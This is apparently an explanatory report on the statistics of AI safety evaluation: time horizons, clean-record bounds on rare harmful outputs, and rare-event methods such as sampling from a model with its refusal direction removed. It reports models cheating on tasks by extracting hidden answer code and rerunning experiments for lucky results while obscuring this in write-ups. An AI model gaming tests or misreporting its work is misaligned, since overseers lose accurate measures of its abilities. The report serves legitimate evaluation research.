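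The estimates also depend on choices that have little to do with the model. In one check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only have improved its record. A few failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) also found that moving to an expanded task suite in January lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

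The human completion times used to calculate time horizons are noisy. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of the exact level one has reached, which makes them harder to use for thresholds that are set at a specific level.

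The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data using item response theory and allowed for a nonlinear relationship between human completion time and difficulty. It found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have increased tenfold.

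They also found that repeated attempts add less than they seem to. If attempts were independent, a model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. Much of the uncertainty is about which tasks a model can do at all, and repeating the same tasks does little to reduce that uncertainty.

### Two failures that were not alike

The clearest recent example of a graded result that would lose detail if reduced to pass or fail comes from AI research, a capability that developers track because it could speed up AI progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The benchmark for success was a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself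 from its earlier mistakes.

Both models would fail a test of whether their methods matched the human one. The graded results show that Fable 5's method brought no improvement, while Sol's achieved 15% of the human method's gain. If the next model's method achieved 60%, a developer that had kept only the pass-fail results would see three failures in a row and miss the steep rise in scores.

But arriving at the 15% took a lot of judgement. Judged generously, Sol achieved 35%. Its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the evaluators compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains outside the task. Both models had also rerun nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make their methods look better. Their write-ups obscured this, so researchers found it only by examining the work closely. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying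 earlier methods it had access to, so 15% may overstate how much it invented.

Scores from later models can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but its training data probably included the human paper. It partly reconstructed that paper's method from memory and built its own on the result. A chart of the scores would make AI appear to be getting better at discovery, even though much of the latest gain came from memory.

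The choice of what counts as success can matter more than the statistics. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

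Judges add errors when a task has no answer that software can check. If a judge's errors vary as much as the model's performance does between runs, the score keeps only half the information it would have with a perfect judge. An error-free automatic check that records only pass or fail is better than this noisy score for a model right at the cut-off, where it keeps 64%, but much worse for a model two standard deviations away, where it keeps 13%. Using AI models as judges doesn't remove the problem. In METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

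People may also be tempted to extrapolate from graded scores. An attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a 10% success rate, so a tester might want to know how long a task can be for a model to succeed that often. The formula gives 108 hours for a model with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 1, but METR's suite in early 2026 had no task longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same relationship between time and difficulty. METR also does not publish a horizon for 99% reliability, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

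### Whether a binary decision needs more than a binary result

A developer must eventually release a model or hold it back, and a detailed score can change that decision. In the network test, suppose an official has a prior of 5% and follows Kaur's rule, releasing a model only when the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. If told only that the model had not reached the threshold, the official would put the odds at about 1 to 160 and release it. If told that the model had succeeded twice, the official would put them at 1 to 45 and hold it back. The decision should depend on the probability of danger, and a cut-off on the test result is only a rough substitute for that probability.

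People also differ on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. A regulator who considered it 1,000 times as bad would accept a model with no successes, whose odds of being dangerous are 1 to 1,300, but not one with a single success, whose odds are 1 to 250. Readers who have the number of successes can apply any cut-off they like, but they can't recover that number from a verdict. Many decisions after a test are also matters of degree, such as how soon to test again or how much to spend on safeguards in the meantime.

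A verdict can still be more reliable than the score reported with it. METR did not trust any of its three figures for Sol, yet it concluded that the model fell short of the critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

The better argument for verdicts is that fixing the cut-off beforehand leaves a developer under commercial pressure less room to dismiss an unwelcome result. But the developer can do this and still publish the score, so the argument doesn't justify withholding it.

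A graded rate also helps in choosing the cut-off. Duvenaud's team measured how often models succeeded at sabotage in single interactions, simulated the hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year of deployment, and worked backwards to a tolerable rate. Duvenaud acknowledged that this did not settle exactly where to put the threshold. But the exercise shows that even very small rates can matter, since a model that did serious damage in one interaction in 100,000 would be expected to do so several times a year.

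## How many trials it takes to bound a rare behaviour

A model that does serious damage in one interaction in 100,000 will almost certainly do none in a test of a few hundred prompts. A test with no failures can only set an upper bound on the failure rate, and more trials lower that bound.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that each trial is one prompt, and that the model misbehaves with probability p on each, independently of the others. The chance that n prompts produce no misbehaviour is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound, testers look for the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

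(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated it for surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths in a series of operations. Eypasch and colleagues recommended the rule for more than 30 patients. For smaller numbers, the exact formula is safer.

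| Trials with no event | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one such test in 20 would show no instances of the behaviour. It does not mean that this model's rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, since that probability would also depend on the prior.

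The bound rises if the behaviour occurs even once or twice. In the network test, where each trial is a whole attempt at the attack, 50 attempts with no successes give an upper bound of 5.8%. One success raises it to 9.1%, and two raise it to 12%. The official's negative result included two successes, so it is compatible with the 10% success rate that defined the threshold.

A behaviour that occurs once in a million uses would occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about three million clean trials, meaning trials in which the behaviour never appears. After only 2,100 clean trials, the rate could still be high enough to produce 1.4 million events in a billion uses. To be 95% confident that a deployment would average less than one event, testers would need three times as many clean trials as there will be uses. Direct testing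 can't do this for a popular model, so researchers use indirect methods such as importance sampling, which deliberately draws riskier cases more often.

The 1.4 million is an upper bound and would make a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use upper bounds out of caution can be misled when they put those bounds into further calculations. Supposedly neutral priors don't solve the problem, because they give different estimates. After 2,100 clean prompts, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely implies about 480,000 events in a billion uses, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, implies about 240,000. The paper recommends building a prior from everything known about the case, which for an AI model might include how its predecessors behaved.

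### How much a clean record should change someone's mind

Kaur asks how strongly a clean record favours one rate over another. Let p be the rate of harmful responses in an unacceptable model and rp the rate in an acceptable one, where r is a fraction. The likelihood ratio of n clean prompts is:

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Kaur sets r at one half because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the worse model would produce a clean record 59% of the time and the better one 77% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 59/77, or about 0.77. A clean record would therefore lower the probability that the tested model is the worse one from 50% to about 44%.

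The formula can also give the number of prompts needed to reduce the odds of danger by a chosen factor F:

n ≈ ln F / (p (1 − r))

Kaur uses the exact version to work out how many clean prompts support each kind of claim.

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of danger fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would look clean less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
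| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A behaviour that is ten times rarer requires a test ten times larger. AdvBench is big enough for a tenfold update about behaviour at a rate of 1%, but it would need almost 90 times as many prompts for the same update at 0.01%. The standard in the second row is different because it does not depend on how the acceptable model would perform. A model with a 1% rate would produce 299 clean responses in a row 5% of the time, and a model with a 0.5% rate would do so 22% of the time. So a record that excludes 1% at the usual confidence level favours 0.5% over 1% by a factor of only 4.5.

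Kaur then reverses the calculation. If testers can run at most N independent trials, a clean record can reduce the odds by a factor of F only for behaviours more frequent than:

p_min ≈ ln F / (N (1 − r))

With N at 100,000, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000 for a factor of two and about 9 in 100,000 for a factor of 100. Kaur argues that below the boundary, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that the rates of help with biological or chemical weapons fall below the boundary, because those rates are mostly unmeasured.

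The limit of 100,000 is an assumption. A developer could exceed it with short prompts graded by software, but could not come close if each trial were an attempted network attack that took hours. Testers can also change the rate they are trying to detect. A stricter judge that counts borderline responses as harmful will record more harmful responses, which may move a category above the boundary without any extra prompts. A more discriminating test method would also help.

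The choice of r, the acceptable model's rate, matters just as much. People often want to know whether a model does something 1% of the time or practically never, which is easier to distinguish than 1% from 0.5%. With r near zero, the test needs about half as many prompts: 230 clean prompts instead of 458 for a tenfold update at 1%, and 459 instead of 915 for a hundredfold one. The boundary also halves. If r were 0.9%, a tenfold update would take about 2,300 prompts. Whether 500 prompts are enough therefore depends on both rates.

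### When one failure outweighs a clean record

Kaur also compares a clean record with a record that contains exactly one harmful response. The likelihood ratio for the latter is:

(1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^(n − 1)

For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, this is 1.54, or 0.63 bits toward danger, while a clean record provides 0.38 bits toward safety. The single failure is therefore the stronger evidence. The two are equal at a crossing rate of about:

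ln(1/r) / (2n (1 − r))

This rate is 0.13% for 520 prompts and about 7 in a million for 100,000 prompts. A clean record provides more evidence when the behaviour is more frequent. Kaur calculates that, at a rate of 1%, a clean record on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm.

In that last comparison, the worse model, at 1%, would be expected to give about five harmful responses in 520 and the better one two or three. A single harmful response is fewer than expected from either, so it is evidence for the better model. Kaur notes that a single failure switches from counting against the model to counting for it at twice the crossing rate, about 0.27% here. The range from 0.13% to 0.27% is the only one where a failure counts against the model but a clean record outweighs it. Above that range, both results favour safety, the clean record more strongly.

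The comparison also depends heavily on r. Suppose the worse model's rate is again 0.1%, but an acceptable model's rate is a thousand times lower instead of half as high. One harmful response in 520 trials then multiplies the odds of danger by almost 600, rather than by 1.54, while a clean record divides them by only 1.7. If an acceptable model could never produce the response, one genuine instance would show that the model is dangerous, however many clean trials there were.

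### Detecting a difference between two models

Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is harder than bounding one model's rate of harmful responses. Suppose the old model gives harmful responses to 1% of prompts and the new one to 0.5%. On 520 prompts each, they would average 5.2 and 2.6 harmful responses. The difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 across repeated runs, which is larger than the expected difference of 2.6.

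In Kaur's simulations, such a comparison had 23% power with a benchmark the size of AdvBench and 59% with one of 2,100 prompts. To reach the conventional 80%, testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model, or about 4,700 if they also wanted to detect a change for the worse. If the halving were from 0.1%, the 3,700 would rise to about 37,000. By contrast, 299 prompts that all fail to elicit the behaviour are enough to bound one model's rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

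A benchmark that is large enough to bound a rate can therefore still be far too small to compare two rates. Developers should be especially careful about claiming that an update caused "no significant increase" in harmful responses. With 520 prompts per model, a test would miss a doubling of the harmful response rate from 0.5% to 1% about three times in four.

### Testing for absence and stopping early

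Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the absence of a capability as a claim that testers must demonstrate. Testers first assume that the model's success rate is at or above a threshold. They may reject that assumption and conclude that the capability is absent at that level only if their results would be improbable under it.

In the network test, a model with a 10% success rate would succeed at most once in 50 attempts only 3.4% of the time, so zero or one success would justify the claim at the usual 5% level. It would succeed at most twice 11% of the time, so the official's two successes would not justify the claim. But with a limit of one success, a safe model that succeeds in 2% of attempts would fail to receive a verdict of absence about 26% of the time.

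Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings came from tests with too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the policy claims based on them. If every attempt fails, testers need 29 attempts to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 10%, and 299 to conclude that it is below 1%. Ten failed attempts are too few for either conclusion.

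Testers can save some trials by checking the evidence as they go. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once the ratio reaches an upper or lower limit. The ratio compares how likely the results would be from a dangerous model and from a safe one. Suppose again that a dangerous model succeeds in 10% of attempts and a safe one in 2%, and that the testers accept a 5% risk of error in each direction. Each failure then multiplies the ratio by about 0.92, each success multiplies it by five, and the testers stop when it falls to 1/19 or rises to 19. A model that never succeeds reaches the lower limit after 35 attempts, and each success on the way adds roughly another 20. For a safe model, the sequential test averages roughly 55 attempts, compared with 89 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. This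 is close to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's general result that the test saves up to 40% of trials on average when the capability is absent.

The limits must be set in advance. Testers who check an ordinary test after every attempt and stop as soon as it looks favourable will make false claims more often than the stated 5%, because each check is another opportunity to stop on a lucky result. Statisticians call a test anytime-valid if its error rate holds whenever testers stop. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) applies such tests to a related problem, deciding whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither, within a set tolerance. It also uses an AI judge to choose which answers people should check, and people need to check fewer answers when the judge is more accurate.

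Bounding a rare behaviour still takes many trials with early stopping, since a 40% saving on three million trials leaves 1.8 million. Other adaptive methods may save even less on rare behaviour. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a method that directs extra samples to the prompts where the model's behaviour is most uncertain. The method needed 43–44% fewer responses on benchmarks of AI agents, but had little advantage on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the model refused nearly all of them in the same way.

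Testing for more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. If a model is exactly at the threshold for 20 capabilities, and each test has an independent 5% chance of this error, the chance of at least one error is 64%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, so each of 20 tests is allowed only a 0.25% chance of error. At a threshold of 1%, this raises the number of clean trials needed per capability from 299 to 597. The Simes correction ranks the results by strength and is less strict with the weaker ones, but in its basic form it shows only that at least one of the capabilities is absent.

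A developer that releases a model only when every test supports absence needs neither correction. It would release a model with a dangerous capability only if the test for that capability wrongly supported absence, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other tests there are. A correction matters when the developer publishes a separate claim about each capability.

### Trials that resemble one another

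All these numbers are calculated for independent trials, but benchmarks often use many prompts written from one template, or several responses to the same prompt. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the others, so the extra versions add less information than the same number of independent trials would.

The standard correction divides the number of trials by the design effect:

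design effect = 1 + (m − 1) ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical). The result is the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and AdvBench's 520 prompts would be as informative as about 274 independent prompts.

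Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation, and it can exaggerate the loss for clean records. Putting 274 into the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1%. A beta-binomial model, which lets each template have its own rate, gives about 0.8%, compared with 0.57% if the prompts were independent.

Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. With a correlation of 0.17, they provided as much information as about 1,716 independent responses. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, the correlation between questions built from the same rule was about 0.9, so several thousand questions provided only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this increased the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.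 *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could triple the standard error on real benchmarks.

However many times testers repeat a single prompt, the responses can't provide more information than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked language models to classify the same items ten times each. On one benchmark, ten answers provided as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Testers who can collect 1,000 responses and want to find rare behaviour will usually learn more from 1,000 different prompts than from 100 prompts repeated ten times.

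Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that on 4 of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters most to them. Readers can't calculate that rate because the model card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

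The card mentions that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples. That is far above the average rate, so the responses to that prompt were not independent draws at the average rate. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials, and none with the information needed to correct for clustering.

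### From single attempts to a campaign

An attacker, or an AI agent acting on its own, may try many times and learn or keep something from each attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what we can conclude about such a campaign from a clean record on tests that start the model separately at each milestone of a task.

The number of trials needed depends on how much progress the model loses when it fails. Suppose a task has k milestones, the model passes each with a small probability p, and the campaign allows B attempts, each at a single milestone. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is about Bp^k. If it keeps all its progress, the chance is about (Bp)^k / k!, which grows much faster as B increases.

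They apply this to a 2024 test in which two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Under their assumptions, these results show with 97.5% confidence that a campaign of up to 185 attempts has at most a 1% chance of success if each failure sends the model back to the start. If the model keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only ten attempts. The gap widens in longer campaigns. To show that a million attempts at a four-milestone task have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, testers would need about 1,200 runs without a success if each failure sends the model back to the start, and 16 million if it keeps its progress.

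Like other milestone estimates, this one can be wrong if the model finds another route or if the prepared starting points are unrepresentative. It also assumes that the model doesn't improve during the campaign and that successes at different steps don't share a cause. If the same trick unlocks every step, a model that finds it will pass all four, and multiplying four small probabilities will greatly understate the risk. A test report that gives only the number of failed runs omits the information needed to check these assumptions.

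### When a trial count answers the wrong question

An upper bound applies only to the kind of prompts the testers used, which may differ from real ones. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble a sample of 9,089 real user requests. Most of those users were not attacking the model, so the benchmarks may still represent attacks well, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

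A rate is most useful for measuring propensity, since one success may be enough to establish a capability. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio of a reproduced success as 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the testing procedure would report a success from a model without the capability. If that chance is 1%, one such success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100. Testers who want to strengthen the finding will usually learn more from checking that the success was genuine than from running another hundred attempts.

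The rate matters again when assessing what an attacker could do with the capability. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts still has a 95% chance of at least one success. One success is enough if the attacker can recognise it, as when a server has been wiped. But a novice who receives 300 sets of laboratory instructions, of which three would work, may be unable to tell which three.

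## Estimating rates too rare to observe directly

Some behaviours are too rare to show up in any benchmark of practical size, so several research groups have tried to learn more from each trial. Their methods can estimate a rate of one in 10,000 from a few hundred responses and, in small models, a rate of one in a billion. But these methods depend on assumptions that plain sampling doesn't need.

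### A prompt has a probability of causing harm

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. If this probability is low, a test that takes one response per prompt will usually miss the behaviour.

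In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five openly available, safety-trained models. For each request, they first generated one response by choosing the most probable token at every step, then sampled 10,000 responses at random.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one response | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
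|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 responses per request, and to more requests beyond that.

A small AI judge decided which responses were harmful, and with 10,000 responses per request, even rare errors can distort the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to succeed against a model that never gave a harmful answer. The judge must have been more reliable than that on Olmo-3-7B, where 17.9% of requests appeared to succeed. Even if every flagged response from that model was a mistake, that implies only about one false alarm in 50,000 responses. The judge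 may have made more errors on the other models, but the differences between models suggest that much of the increase is real.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare response by making it more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues first make a less safe version of the model. They record the original model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on harmful and harmless requests, and call the average difference between the two a "refusal direction". Partly removing that direction from the activations while the model writes makes it refuse less often.

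They then bring this version closer to the original, by blending the two models' token probabilities or by letting the unsafe version write only the opening of each response. They try a range of settings on a tenth of the requests and keep the one that should give the least noisy estimates. Finally, they sample responses from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe version:

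estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here k is the number of responses, and h(x) is 1 if the judge labels response x harmful and 0 if not. The original model writes x with probability p(x), and the unsafe version writes it with probability q(x).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two possible harmful answers to a prompt.

| Response | Probability, original model | Probability, unsafe version | Weight |
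|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 6 in 100,000 | 30% | 0.0002 |
| Harmful answer B | 4 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0004 |
| Any harmless answer | the remainder | 60% | counts as zero |

In 100 responses from the unsafe version, testers would expect 30 of A and 10 of B. The weights add up to 30 × 0.0002 + 10 × 0.0004 = 0.01. Dividing by 100 gives 0.0001, the original model's true rate of one in 10,000. Across repeated tests, the estimate would vary by about 13% either way. Testers would need about 560,000 responses from the original model to get the same precision. If they sampled only 100 responses from it, they would see no harmful answer 99% of the time.

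In practice, the savings are much smaller, because a model can phrase a harmful answer in many ways and the unsafe version doesn't make them all more likely by the same factor. Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 responses were enough to estimate rates around one in 10,000.

### The routes an unsafe version misses

The method can fail without any visible sign. Suppose the unsafe version in the example gave answer B only once in 100,000 responses, so that B's weight was 4. About 999 out of 1,000 tests would then contain no B, and their estimates of the rate would be about 6 in 100,000, which is 40% too low. The estimate from the remaining test would be about 4%, or 400 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but a tester who runs the method once will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low. The error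 would be larger if A were the less common answer in the original model.

Testers can partly protect themselves by drawing half their responses from the original model. The rule of three still applies to that half, so they keep a guaranteed upper bound, though a much looser one than importance sampling seems to offer.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, treat missed routes to a rare event as the central difficulty. They retrain the model to make the event more common, and penalise it for departing too far from the original. Without that penalty, training tends to concentrate on the few routes it finds first. They warn that unsampled responses may still be important even when the weights are spread evenly among the sampled ones.

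They also needed events whose true probability they could estimate precisely in another way, so they mostly used the appearance of a particular token in a short text. On GPT-2 Small, a model of about 120 million parameters, they studied tokens that appear in one in 10 million to one in 100 million texts of 50 tokens. Their method needed about 1,100 responses to come within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling. Including retraining, it used about 1/950 as much compute as plain sampling.

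The advantage shrank for more complicated events. When a text had to contain three given words in any order, the method was 11 times as efficient as plain sampling for the rarest of five events, but less efficient for the other four. An AI agent gaining extra permissions and deleting a database is an even more complicated event. For such events, Yang and colleagues suggest training toward a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, and then counting only the attempts that complete the whole event.

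They note that Angell and colleagues checked their method only against reference rates of one in 10,000 or higher. Some of the estimates in that earlier work are below one in a million, and nobody has confirmed those.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require building an unsafe version of the model. Testers pause the original model while it writes, copy the partial answers that seem most likely to turn harmful, and drop some of the others. Suppose that 100 partial answers each carry a weight of 0.01, and two seem likely to turn harmful. Testers might replace those two with 50 copies at 0.0004 each and keep 50 of the other 98 at 0.0196 each, so the total weight is still 1. If one of the copies ends in a harmful answer, it adds only 0.0004 to the estimated rate.

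Testers use the model's activations to judge which partial answers are likely to lead to harmful responses. Poor judgements make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. Testers can also change their definition of harm afterwards and reuse the same responses, whereas an unsafe version of the model built for one definition may miss important ways of reaching responses that are harmful under another.

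### From one prompt to the worst of many

These methods estimate the rate for one wording of a request, but rewording the request can change that rate enormously. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For a question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer in about one in a million responses to the original wording, but in 19% of responses to the worst rewording. Developers therefore need to know how likely the worst prompt in a whole deployment is to produce a harmful answer.

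Jones and colleagues forecast this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a test set and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for n prompts:

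highest expected score = c + k ln n

The constants c and k come from the fitted line. Under this fit, the exponent of the worst prompt's elicitation probability shrinks by the same fraction each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁵, so the exponent has shrunk by a sixth. The worst in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^−4.17, or one in 15,000, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^−3.47, or one in 3,000.

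The researchers tried this on AI-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

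The forecasts that missed seem to have been far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, an error that large in the wrong direction could matter more than how accurate the forecasts typically are.

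As a proxy for harm, most of these tests also used the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, which researchers can easily calculate from its token probabilities. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full responses and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

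A deployment can be risky even if no single prompt is. If users send n prompts and each gets one response, the chance of at least one harmful response is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 10,000 prompts that each have an elicitation probability of one in 5,000, this comes to 86%.

Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches, using importance sampling to measure 30% of their reworded requests and predict the worst of the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but they divided the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request were almost certainly in both groups. Predicting the response to an entirely new kind of request would be harder.

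### Searching for rare inputs

Other researchers use multilevel splitting to estimate how often a random input would trigger a rare output. This method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can become nine stages, with one in ten cases passing each stage. Testers keep the cases that pass a stage, make variations of them, and run those through the next stage.

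Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate such rates from a model's activations. They fit a statistical distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, then search it for activations that would make the model output a chosen token. They tested the method on transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) with one to four layers, for tokens with output rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimates are unreliable if the fitted distribution differs from the real one.

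Earlier methods that searched for actual text often found no trigger and so estimated a rate of zero. Another earlier method, which also worked with activations, tended to overestimate. The new method was better or nearly tied when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but when underestimates counted much more, the earlier activation-based method's tendency to overestimate became an advantage.

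These methods need access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's responses. The researchers generate random vectors and use a second model's vocabulary to turn them into prompts. They keep the prompts that produce the most severe behaviour, vary them, and repeat. If they keep a tenth of the prompts in each of two rounds and 30% of the final set reach the target severity, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

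Researchers needed as few as 200 responses to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers. But a second model generates the prompts, and using a different one can give a very different rate. The researchers therefore describe their results as controlled reference measures for comparing models, rather than estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

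The method also needs a score that rises gradually toward the harmful outcome. The length of an answer is such a score, but many harms are scored only as yes or no. If every attempt that fails to wipe the server scores zero, testers can't tell which failures to keep. Testers could give partial scores for reaching milestones, but only if the model passes through those milestones on its way to the harmful outcome.

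### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI estimates rates in ordinary use more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations between users and an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next response, and an AI grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses showing each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, they grade its responses in real use the same way and compare the rates with the forecasts.

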